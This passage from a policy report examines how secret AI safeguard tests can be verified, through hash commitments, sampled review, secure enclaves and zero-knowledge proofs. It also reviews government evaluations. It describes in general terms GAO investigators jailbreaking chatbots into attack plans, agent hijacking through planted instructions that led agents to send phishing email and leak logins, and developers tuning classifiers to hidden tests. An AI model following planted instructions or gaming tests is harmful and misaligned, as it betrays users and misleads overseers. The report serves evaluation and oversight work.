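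Outsiders can use the public part to estimate how much of the hidden part is mislabelled, even if they never run the test. If they read 300 public requests, chosen at random, and judge 15 to be mislabelled, the error rate in the hidden part is probably between 3% and 8%. This works only if the tester split the requests between the two parts at random, which outsiders must take on trust unless the tester proves it by technical means.

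When a test covers weapons, it may be impossible to split the prompts at random into public and hidden parts, because the tester has to hide the most dangerous ones. The public part is then milder, so results on it are a weaker guide to results on the hidden part. Testers can still publish some prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a safeguard test that covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as terrorism and crime, has 1,010 prompts written to get past safeguards, and Scale has published 500 of them. *Fortress* pairs each of the 1,010 with a harmless prompt to check whether models refuse too much. Scale also uses private prompts for its ranking, to guard against models that have learned the public ones.

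### How a hidden set wears out

A hidden test set loses value with use, because a tester who sends requests to a model on the developer's computers gives the developer a copy of them. The developer may promise not to read the requests or train on them, but outsiders usually can't check whether it keeps that promise. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5 for this reason.

A developer can also learn about a hidden test from its scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a classifier to a hidden test of 500 requests and learns only each version's block rate. All 20 have a true block rate of 95%, but they miss different requests. By luck, the best version will typically score nearly 97%. If the developer releases that version and quotes its score, the classifier will seem to miss about a third fewer requests than it really does. The developer can raise the score further by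 changing one rule at a time and keeping each change that helps. This tunes the classifier to the hidden requests, even though the developer never reads them.

Tests can become less useful even without such feedback, because models change. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well individual tasks distinguish between models and found that many no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. Questions that every new model answers correctly don't help compare the models' capabilities, and the same is true of using harmful requests that every product blocks to compare safeguards. If a test set fills up with such requests, block rates rise towards 100% while attackers move on to newer techniques.

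A tester can keep a secret test set useful for longer by limiting how often each developer may submit a product and by giving developers only rounded scores. It can also replace part of the set each year, keeping some of the old requests so that scores from different years remain comparable. Outsiders need to know how many times the developer took the test before the result it quotes and when the tester last renewed the requests, and disclosing these facts would not help anyone cheat.

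Once the tester retires a request, the developer gains nothing by tuning to it, so the tester can publish it unless it would still help an attacker. Outsiders could then check how well the retired requests matched the threat and how many were mislabelled. Their checks would come too late for the product already tested, but would give some evidence of how far to trust the same tester's next set.

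## Ways to check a secret test without publishing it

Outsiders can check a secret test set before the tester retires its requests. The tester can prove that nobody has altered the set, let reviewers read a random part of it, or run it on a computer that hides it from the developer.

### Fixing the test in advance with a hash

A cryptographic commitment is a short published code that fixes a secret file. To make one, the tester uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a code. The tester then follows three steps:

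1. It puts the requests, the scoring code and the analysis plan into one file and adds a salt, which is a long random number.
2. It computes hash(salt + file) and publishes the result before sending any request to the product.
3. After the test, it gives the file and the salt to a reviewer, who computes the hash again and compares.

If the codes match, the reviewer knows that the tester did not swap requests or rewrite the scoring rule after seeing the results. The salt prevents guessing. Without it, anyone who suspected that a short file contained "How do I write ransomware?" could hash that sentence and compare the codes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which applies the same technique to training data, explains that the random salt hides the content and the hash function binds the publisher to it.

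The plan should cover more than the requests. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes that evaluators of AI research agents register the model, tools, budgets, stopping rule and statistical analysis before the run. A red team can't list its attacks in advance, but it can commit to its goal, hours and scoring rule. UK AISI already writes down its methods and headline claims in advance, and it could publish a hash of them. The hash would reveal nothing, but a reviewer could later use it to confirm that the claims had not changed.

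A dishonest tester could still commit to five test sets and open only the one with the result it wanted. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* counts every audit that begins, including unfinished ones, against a fixed allowance for error. A government tester could do much the same by publishing a list of every test it starts. A dishonest tester could also commit to one set and run another, so the commitment has to be tied to the record of the run. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes software for testing AI agents that currently produces unsigned reports, which anyone who handles them could edit. Its developers plan to add signatures, along with hashes of the test description and the versions tested.

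A hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was published, so if CAISI published one now, it could not show that the file is the same one used in the June test of Fable 5.

The main limit of a commitment is that it proves only that the test did not change, even if the test was a bad one. A tester could commit to 1,000 harmless requests, such as requests for cake recipes, later reveal the unaltered file, and pass the check.

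Hashes can also protect an answer key. *Hashmarks* (2023) describes a scheme in which experts write questions and answers about dangerous research, and an auditor shares the questions with hashed answers. Anyone who knows an answer can hash it to confirm that it is right, but the hashes reveal little to anyone else. The experts use a deliberately slow hash function to make it harder to find short answers by trying many guesses. Because answers must match exactly, the scheme suits capability tests better than safeguard tests, where graders have to judge long, freely worded answers.

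### Opening single items with a hash tree

With one hash for the whole file, a reviewer has to see everything or nothing. A hash tree lets the tester open one item at a time. For a set of four requests, each with its own salt, the tester computes:

a = hash(request 1 + salt 1), and b, c and d in the same way for requests 2, 3 and 4

e = hash(a + b), f = hash(c + d)

root = hash(e + f)

The tester publishes only the root. To open request 3, it shows the reviewer that request, its salt, and the codes d and e. The reviewer computes c, then f, then the root, and checks that the result matches the published root. The number of extra codes grows only as log₂ of the number of requests, so opening one request out of 1,024 takes ten extra codes. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a paper on the privacy of transport data, adds that opening one item this way reveals nothing about the others.

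A random sample of opened items can show how many are faulty, for example because the request is harmless or the answer key is wrong. If a share q of the items is faulty and a reviewer opens n at random, then

chance of opening at least one faulty item = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the items are faulty, a reviewer who opens 59 at random has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one faulty item. So if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the faulty share is probably below 5%. For the same chance of detecting a fault rate of 10%, the reviewer would need only 29 items, but detecting 1% would take 299. These samples are large enough for a set of any size, though a small set needs slightly fewer. The figures are correct only if the reviewer recognises every faulty item they open. With 5% of items faulty, a reviewer who notices only half of the faults has about a 78% chance of finding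 one in 59 items.

The tester must not choose the sample. If 50 of its 1,000 requests are faulty, it can pick 59 good ones, and every code will match. Letting the tester draw at random in private is hardly better, because about one random sample in 20 contains no faulty items and the tester can redraw until it gets a clean sample. It is safer for the tester to publish the root, the number of items and a rule for turning lottery results into item numbers, then use the next national lottery draw to select the sample.

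Some items may be too sensitive to show even to the reviewer. If the tester withholds a randomly selected item, the reviewer should report that. Otherwise, the tester could again shape the sample without readers knowing.

After the test, the tester can build another tree from the transcripts and scores, so that reviewers can check the grading too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for grant applications, using a signed and dated record that links the application, the model, the scoring criteria and the result. In a safeguard test, such a record would stop a tester from reporting one version's score under another version's name.

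### Cleared reviewers

Whoever reads the opened items from a test on weapons or cyberattacks needs expertise in the subject and sometimes a security clearance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how private auditors could examine AI companies under similar conditions, and most of its arrangements would also work for reviewers of a government test. Under the paper's proposal, only part of the team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public gets a summarised or redacted report, while company boards, executives and some regulators get the full one. The company under review may correct factual errors but may not influence the conclusions.

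For a CAISI test, the full report could go to GAO, which already has a legal right to most of CAISI's files. Before anyone reads a request, the reviewers and the agency should agree on what the public statement will cover. Without revealing any request, the statement could include how many items were drawn, opened and found faulty, whether the hashes matched, and whether the published verdict follows from the results.

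The reviewers will sometimes disagree. One might judge three of 59 requests faulty and another eight, because they differ on whether a request to scan a network is harmful. A useful statement gives both counts and the reason for the difference. If the reviewers have to agree on one sentence, readers will get the mildest wording that everyone can accept.

Readers must still trust people they don't know, and the government whose test is under review probably decided who got clearance. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, consider the objection that the public should simply see evaluations and judge their quality. They find this objection compelling, but suggest accrediting evaluators and publishing more about tests on less sensitive subjects. With accreditation, readers would know that a reviewer is competent, but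 not whether a particular review was thorough.

### Replication by a second laboratory

A second laboratory can repeat the test. Using the same hidden requests checks whether the first laboratory ran the test and graded the responses properly, but both laboratories will get a misleading result if the requests are bad. The second laboratory can instead write its own requests for the same threat model, to check whether the result depended on the original set. If the two results then differ, the difference is harder to interpret because it could come from the requests, the grading or chance.

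Even published AI tests are seldom repeated by a second party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected over 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those gaps may reflect different settings rather than mistakes. Still, one laboratory's score is a less reliable guide to what another would find than most readers probably assume.

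Government institutes already work together on tests. In a joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led on cybersecurity. To replicate a result, both would have to test the same thing separately. Each could publish a hash of its result before they compare, so that neither adjusts its result towards the other's. They should then publish both results, since an average would hide any disagreement. Sharing the hidden test set gives one more organisation the chance to leak it, which is a reason for the second institute to write its own.

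### Secure enclaves

Reviewers and laboratories can check a test set, but the tester still has to send it to the developer's computers. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of conflict a mutual privacy problem, in which each side wants to hide something the other needs. The developer hides the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its design and sometimes its exact version, though the tester needs to know at least the version. The developer wants assurance that the tester stays within agreed limits, and may want to watch its work, but the tester hides its requests and scoring methods. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer can abuse knowledge of the methods, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its cars to detect an official emissions test and change how their emission controls worked.

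A secure enclave offers a technical way out. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, defines an enclave as an environment on the processor that is isolated from everything else on the machine, so that data stay protected even while a program is using them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who don't trust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
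2. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
3. The chip signs the list of hashes together with a fresh random number from the person asking, which proves that the report is not an old one.
4. The tester and the developer each compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. To know which program a hash stands for, someone has to build the program from its published source and get the same hash.
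5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the requests, both encrypted. The chip also encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory.
6. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Either side can black out parts of its own code. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

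OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such arrangements, tried this in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small, old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute for file transfer and computation. The researcher could see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the exercise as a trial run for cases in which both sides have real secrets.

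Outsiders ran the first test with real secrets in 2026, evaluating Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that August. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, used prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set of its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

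*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges three weaknesses that limit what that pilot proves. The model needed some proprietary Google code that nobody else could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hashes. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from whom AVERI wanted to hide its prompts, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. The paper demonstrates a method but gives no scores, so it offers no evidence about Gemini's safeguards.

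Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran a model with about 744 billion parameters in an enclave on eight processors while recording its internal workings. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the extra running time at 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform, so an independent measurement would be useful. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), CAISI and OpenMined agreed in March to research tests in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. The announcement reports no tests so far.

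Attackers can defeat enclaves too. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether a thief has already extracted the key from the chip, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. Mistakes in the surrounding software can also make enclaves unsafe. The security firm Trail of Bits examined enclaves that Meta had built for WhatsApp and found several flaws that broke the promised privacy, all of which Meta has since fixed. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), warns that any input the enclave fails to measure can become a weakness. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) describes public logs that preserve the signed reports, so that an auditor can find out long afterwards which program ran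 on a given day.

In a safeguard test, an enclave covers only what the developer puts into it, which may not include the classifiers. Even if it does, the signed report doesn't show that the public gets the same system. The enclave also hides the tester's requests from the developer's staff, so they can't monitor the tester's account in the usual way. Enclaves suit fixed lists of requests better than expert attackers, because both sides approve the code before it runs. A red team that rewrites its attack program after every refusal would need a new approval each time.

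*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes replacing a human intermediary with a trusted language model inside the enclave. The model could read the secret requests and report only how many seem faulty. Outsiders would then have to trust its judgement, as they do with any automatic grader.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The assurance comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer runs its model on public inputs and produces a proof along with the answers. Anyone can then check that a model with certain fixed weights achieved the stated score, without seeing the weights.

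South and colleagues demonstrated this on a range of existing models, and the computing power needed varied by model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers eight years of research on proving that a model was trained, tested or used as claimed.

The main obstacle to using such proofs for large chatbots is the amount of computing they need. The proof has to cover every step of the arithmetic, and proving an operation takes far more computing than performing it. A model with ten billion parameters performs roughly 20 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. If it answers 1,000 requests with 500 tokens each, the proof must cover about ten quadrillion operations. Running the same test in an enclave adds only a few per cent to the computing needed.

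These proofs also keep the model's weights private but expose the test requests to the developer, and a secret safeguard test needs to hide those requests. Bucknall and colleagues note that the developer sees the whole audit in the schemes proposed so far, including that of South and colleagues.

In a more modest use of the technique, a government tester could commit to a score for each request and then prove that exactly 12 of the 800 scores are misses, without revealing which ones. This takes little computation, because the proof covers some hashing and counting but no run of the model. It would show that the total matches the committed scores, but not that the answers were graded correctly.

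### A design for one hidden cyber test set

Suppose a government body writes 800 harmful requests and 200 harmless look-alikes to test a chatbot's cyber safeguards, and hopes to reuse them next year. It could combine the methods like this:

| Stage | What happens | What the public gets | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The tester builds a hash tree of the requests and answer keys, and hashes the scoring code and analysis plan | The root, the other hashes, the number of requests in each category, the product version and the date | That the requests match what real attackers ask |
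| Review | A lottery picks 59 harmful requests, and three cleared reviewers read them | Each reviewer's count of faulty requests | The reviewers' skill and independence |
| Test | The tester runs the set in an enclave that holds the model and its classifiers | The chip's signed report, and the numbers of misses and false positives | The chip manufacturer, the cloud provider, and the developer's word that users get the same system |
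| Regrading | The tester commits to the transcripts, and the reviewers regrade every recorded miss and 299 recorded blocks picked by lottery | The number of grading mistakes of each kind | That the reviewers grade better than the program did |
| Replication | A second laboratory writes 200 harmful requests of its own and tests the same version | Both results, side by side | That the laboratories don't share a blind spot |

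The review comes before the test so that the tester can still repair the set. If the reviewers find two faulty requests among the 59, the true share of faulty requests in the whole set could be from about 0.4% to 12%. The tester can then search the whole set for similar faults, publish a new root and use the lottery to draw a fresh sample.

Regrading needs the larger sample because misses are rare. Suppose the program records eight misses in 800, a block rate of 99%. If the reviewers regraded 59 of the recorded blocks and found no mistakes, up to about 5% of the recorded blocks could still be misses, and the true block rate could be as low as 94%. If they regraded 299 and found no mistakes, the true block rate would probably be at least 98%.

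All the hashes would match even if 790 of the 800 harmful requests concerned ransomware and only ten concerned stolen passwords. Readers could spot this imbalance from the published category counts. They would find it harder to notice that the tester had left out a new kind of attack, so the reviewers should also read the threat model and say what is missing.

Account monitoring needs a separate test. The tester could open ordinary accounts on the public product and use requests that it does not need to keep secret, since the developer will be able to read them.

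The developer may also refuse to put its product in an enclave. The tester would then have to send the requests through the developer's own systems and retire them sooner. It could still publish the root, hold the lotteries and bring in the reviewers, because none of that requires the developer's consent.

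## What published government evaluations disclose

Most readers of a government test have at best a written report, with no hash or signed enclave report. GAO's report on the four chatbots is public, and so are several CAISI evaluations of Chinese models, including one that CAISI ran jointly with UK AISI. All of them contain more information than Anthropic's single sentence about CAISI's tests of Fable 5, but they leave out different things.

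### What a report should state

Researchers have proposed many formats for reporting AI tests. One of the broadest is *Evaluation Cards*, which Reuel and colleagues based on 52 papers about evaluation practice and refined through interviews with 12 people who run tests or use the results. It covers a test from design to publication, including fields for what the tester wanted to measure, how they validated the scoring, what baseline they used and who can get the data. Evaluators need not fill in every field, because people rarely adopted earlier formats that required a lot of extra paperwork.

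STREAM is a narrower standard, for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Reuel and colleagues class it as a partial guide to what a report should contain, with no format for records of individual runs. CAISI's draft guidance applies to any subject, but only to automated benchmarks.

The main headings of *Evaluation Cards* include none for the attackers' hours or the developer's reply. Both matter a great deal when people attack a safeguard, so a checklist for safeguard tests has to add them:

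1. **Claim:** what the tester set out to learn, and what they compared the result with.
2. **System version:** which model and which safeguards they tested, and when.
3. **Access:** what the testers could see or use that the public cannot.
4. **Test set:** what the requests cover, how many there are and who wrote them.
5. **Effort:** who attacked, for how long, and when they would have given up.
6. **Scoring:** what counted as a failure of the safeguard, and who decided.
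7. **Uncertainty:** the number of trials, and the range of true rates that would fit the result.
8. **Limits:** conclusions that the test does not support.
9. **Developer's comments:** the developer's objections and the tester's replies.
10. **Withheld items:** what the tester left out of the report, and why.

Without a list of withheld items, readers cannot tell whether the tester withheld missing information or never collected it. If a report gives no false positive rate, for example, the tester may have measured the rate and withheld it, or may not have sent the harmless requests needed to measure it.

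Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published AI results they collected lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Developers' reports on their own products had the largest gaps. When a developer and a third party reported on the same thing, the third parties disclosed 16.6% of these settings and the developers disclosed none.

### How GAO ran its tests

GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026 and produced a 61-page report, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO chose the four platforms by popularity, using survey and web traffic data. It then randomly assigned two to the explosives scenario and two to the electrical grid scenario, MeriTalk reports.

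Random assignment kept the investigators from giving each platform the scenario in which they expected it to fail. But each platform faced only one scenario, once, so the results are not comparable across platforms. If one platform produced a plan sooner than another, the cause could be the platform, the scenario or luck.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the investigators' methods in more detail. They posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI, using individual accounts and invented identities. They began on free accounts and later paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. Their opening prompts came from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, and failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each new prompt on the previous answer, until they got what they wanted. A tester who had sent only the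 opening prompts would have reported that the safeguards held on all four.

GAO also set a stopping rule. Investigators would end a test once a platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. From this rule, readers can see what a good result for a platform would have been, and that GAO would not have kept testing for weeks until something worked. But the only time given in GAO's summary is "under 12 hours", which could mean 11 hours or 20 minutes. GAO could have published the exact time for each anonymous platform without helping anyone attack it.

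The report is less precise about the products. GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. "Claude 4" and "the GPT-5 series" each cover several models, and a chatbot may switch between models without notifying the user. Because GAO worked without the developers' help, it may not have known exactly which models it was testing.

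### What GAO counted as viable

GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". It did not try to predict whether an attack would succeed, which would also depend on factors such as the police and the weather. By publishing the definition, GAO lets readers see that it set a fairly low bar, since a plan could contain mistakes and still be viable.

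The experts GAO consulted included a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. GAO's Kevin Walsh recalls in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the commander confirmed the explosives instructions would work.

Walsh also told Cybernews that the two platforms with the explosives scenario were "free of hallucinations". This seems to conflict with GAO's report, which notes that one proposed attack date didn't match any scheduled event. FedScoop reports that only two platforms suggested exact dates, and Homeland Security News Wire attributes exact dates to both explosives plans, so the mistake was probably in one of those plans. Walsh may have meant only the instructions for the device. Readers can notice the discrepancy because GAO included errors in its report, even though they slightly weaken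 its main finding.

GAO withheld its prompts and the platforms' identities because the details might help others repeat the experiments, IBTimes UK reports. Press accounts differ on whether it also withheld its techniques. MeriTalk reports that it did, while Homeland Security News Wire says the report catalogues several kinds. GAO may have listed well-known kinds of jailbreak without giving the wording that worked. Walsh told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the findings.

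GAO's stated reason is convincing for the prompts but weaker for the platforms' names, because someone who wanted help with an attack could try all four. But naming the platforms would also have encouraged readers to rank them, and GAO's tests could not support a ranking.

### The companies' objections and GAO's replies

GAO printed letters from all four developers in its report and replied to some of their points, so readers can see which objections it accepted.

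GAO accepted Anthropic's point about the number of trials. After one success in one test, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Treating all four tests as repeated trials of a single product raises the lower limit only to about 40%. GAO's tests therefore provide very little evidence about how often another team would succeed.

GAO also conceded to Anthropic that a controlled comparison with internet searches would be useful, though it had not set out to make one. Such a comparison would need at least two groups with the same task and deadline, one using a chatbot and one using a search engine. Because GAO made no such comparison, its statement that the platforms produced plans in hours "rather than weeks or months" is an estimate, although it appears in the summary alongside GAO's observations.

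OpenAI asked which details in the plans came from ChatGPT and which came from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. If most of the important details came from the investigators, the safeguards did better than the headline suggests. GAO referred OpenAI to its methods description and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

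OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policies, Brinsa reports, so over 99% were acceptable by OpenAI's count. GAO counted one test of ChatGPT, which the safeguards failed. Both counts can be correct, because OpenAI counted responses and GAO counted whole attempts to plan an attack. An attacker may need only three bad answers, or may be able to build a plan from answers that are each acceptable on their own.

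OpenAI's figure is also not a block rate, since many of the requests were harmless. Walsh told an interviewer that one of the companies, probably OpenAI, had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts into three roughly equal groups. The model had given harmless answers in one group, refused in another and steered the user towards something safer in the third. A reader who saw only "99% of responses met our policies" would not learn that the investigators had obtained what they were seeking.

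All four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests, which only a new outside test could confirm. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that it moderates accounts differently according to risk and considers paid US accounts like GAO's less risky than free or foreign ones. GAO may therefore have faced weaker safeguards than a foreign attacker on a free account would. The finding still applies to attackers in the United States, who can buy a subscription too. Readers can weigh the objection because GAO disclosed what kinds of account it used.

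### CAISI's jailbreak and hijacking tests of Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed published safeguard results concern models from Chinese companies. In 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and most of the subjects they covered were capabilities such as software engineering and mathematics.

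CAISI's jailbreak test combined malicious requests with public jailbreak prompts. DeepSeek's model responded to 94% of the malicious requests and the US models to 8%, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95–100% and 5–12%. Since 94% lies outside the first range, the two outlets are probably describing different models or different kinds of request.

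On either set of figures, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, unless the test was tiny. But because the jailbreaks were public, the US companies may have trained their models to resist them, so the 8% is a poor guide to how those models would respond to a new technique. The 94% is more informative, because a model that fails against old, public techniques is unlikely to resist new ones.

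The result also depends on which version of each system was tested. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own computers, not through the companies' online services. This is plausible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, which anyone can download, but it can hardly be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If CAISI reached those two through their developers' services, the developers' classifiers may have blocked some requests that the models alone would have answered. The test would then have compared a DeepSeek model running without such protections with an American product that had more of them. That is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get from each, but not of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

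CAISI also tested agent hijacking. According to NIST, an attacker can hide instructions in the emails, websites and other data an AI agent reads as it works, to make the agent do something its user never asked for, such as sending out the user's passwords. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, plants the attacker's instructions where the agent will read them, and counts how often it follows them. Like CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, this tests how well an agent protects its user rather than how well it resists a malicious user.

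NIST's summary of the evaluation reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using the US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A ratio alone is a poor way to report this result, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, and a company deciding whether to use the agent would want to know which.

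Outsiders can repeat at least some of CAISI's work on hijacking. According to NIST, CAISI's earlier experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings, including a bank and a travel service, each with tools that an agent can use. Because the framework is public, developers can also train their agents on it.

Two later CAISI evaluations contain disclosures that would be useful in any safeguard report. One is a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, but that it may be better at resisting jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI warned that it had tested only prompt-based jailbreaks, and that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around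 its safeguards in other ways (NIST).

That warning takes two sentences and gives attackers nothing new. It shows readers that the finding is relevant mainly to people who use the model through a company's service, where they cannot remove the safeguards. Without it, readers might take "more robust against jailbreaking" to mean that GLM-5.2 is hard to misuse.

The other evaluation, of DeepSeek V4, describes how CAISI set up the model. According to NIST, CAISI named the processors it used, followed the developer's recommended settings and stated how much text the model could process on each task. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's benchmark tests and got the same result, which made a set-up mistake less likely. These were capability tests, but a safeguard tester could make similar checks. Before trying new attacks on Fable 5, for example, CAISI could have measured how often the new classifier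 blocked the Amazon technique and compared the rate with Anthropic's 99%. A large difference would probably have meant that the two had tested different systems or scored the answers differently.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI often publishes safeguard results without the details, as with its 2025 tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, or without the product's name, as in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026, however, it and CAISI published a safeguard finding that named the product, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The finding is in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

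The assessment is mainly a capability test. In one part, models tried to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. NIST's chart of these scores includes 95% confidence intervals.

In the other part, models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens. Because the assessment gives the number of attempts, readers can calculate that this result is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%. The institutes also disclosed that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would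 perform against well-defended companies.

The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block either kind of work and that the model helped without objecting. The Decoder's account gives no number of refusals and does not describe how the testers worded their requests. The wording matters because defenders also write exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is. Many people would want a model to help with a task presented as authorised research, so Kimi K3's compliance is much more damning if the testers posed as criminals.

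The assessment cannot show whether US products have better safeguards, because the institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the 76.2% may overstate how much they would help an attacker. An attacker might get more help from Kimi K3, which is less capable but does not refuse, than from a stronger model that refuses.

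The institutes did not name the US models either (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so outsiders cannot repeat that half of the comparison or tell when it goes out of date. Naming the models would hardly help an attacker, who can guess which US models are the strongest.

### The reports side by side

The table applies the checklist to these evaluations and to the public record of CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards.

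| Item | GAO's chatbot tests | CAISI's tests of DeepSeek models and GLM-5.2 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | CAISI's tests of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each platform gave usable attack information; no baseline | DeepSeek's models resist jailbreaks and hijacking less well than US models | The safeguards did not block exploit writing or network attacks | "Extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's paraphrase |
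| System version | Model families, spring 2026 | Named models | Chinese models named, US models unnamed | "Prior and new safeguards", no test dates |
| Access | Ordinary accounts, free and paid | Downloaded weights for DeepSeek's models | System-level safeguards off for closed US models | Not stated |
| Test set | Two scenarios; sources of the opening prompts | Malicious requests with public jailbreak prompts | 41 browser flaws and a 32-step network attack | Not stated |
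| Effort | Under 12 hours each, with a limit of 24 | Public prompts; processing limits for DeepSeek V4's capability tests | Ten attempts at the network attack, with a token limit | Not stated |
| Scoring | A definition of "viable", applied with experts' help | Share of malicious requests or instructions the model followed | Progress through each attack; no refusal count reported | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | One test per platform, which GAO agrees is too few | No interval on the headline figures | 95% intervals on exploit scores | Not stated |
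| Limits | One point in time; no ranking; no prediction of success | For GLM-5.2, prompt-based jailbreaks only | No defenders in the simulated network | Not stated |
| Developer's comments | Four letters, with some replies | For DeepSeek V4, a comparison with the developer's own scores | None reported | The developer wrote the announcement |
| Withheld items | Prompts and platforms' identities, to prevent copying | Little to withhold where the prompts are public | Names of the US models, with no reason reported | No list |

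GAO disclosed something under every heading without publishing any prompts, so secrecy about prompts does not explain the gaps in the Fable 5 column. Readers can work out from GAO's report that they should not use the results to choose between chatbots, estimate how often an attacker would succeed or judge the models on sale today.

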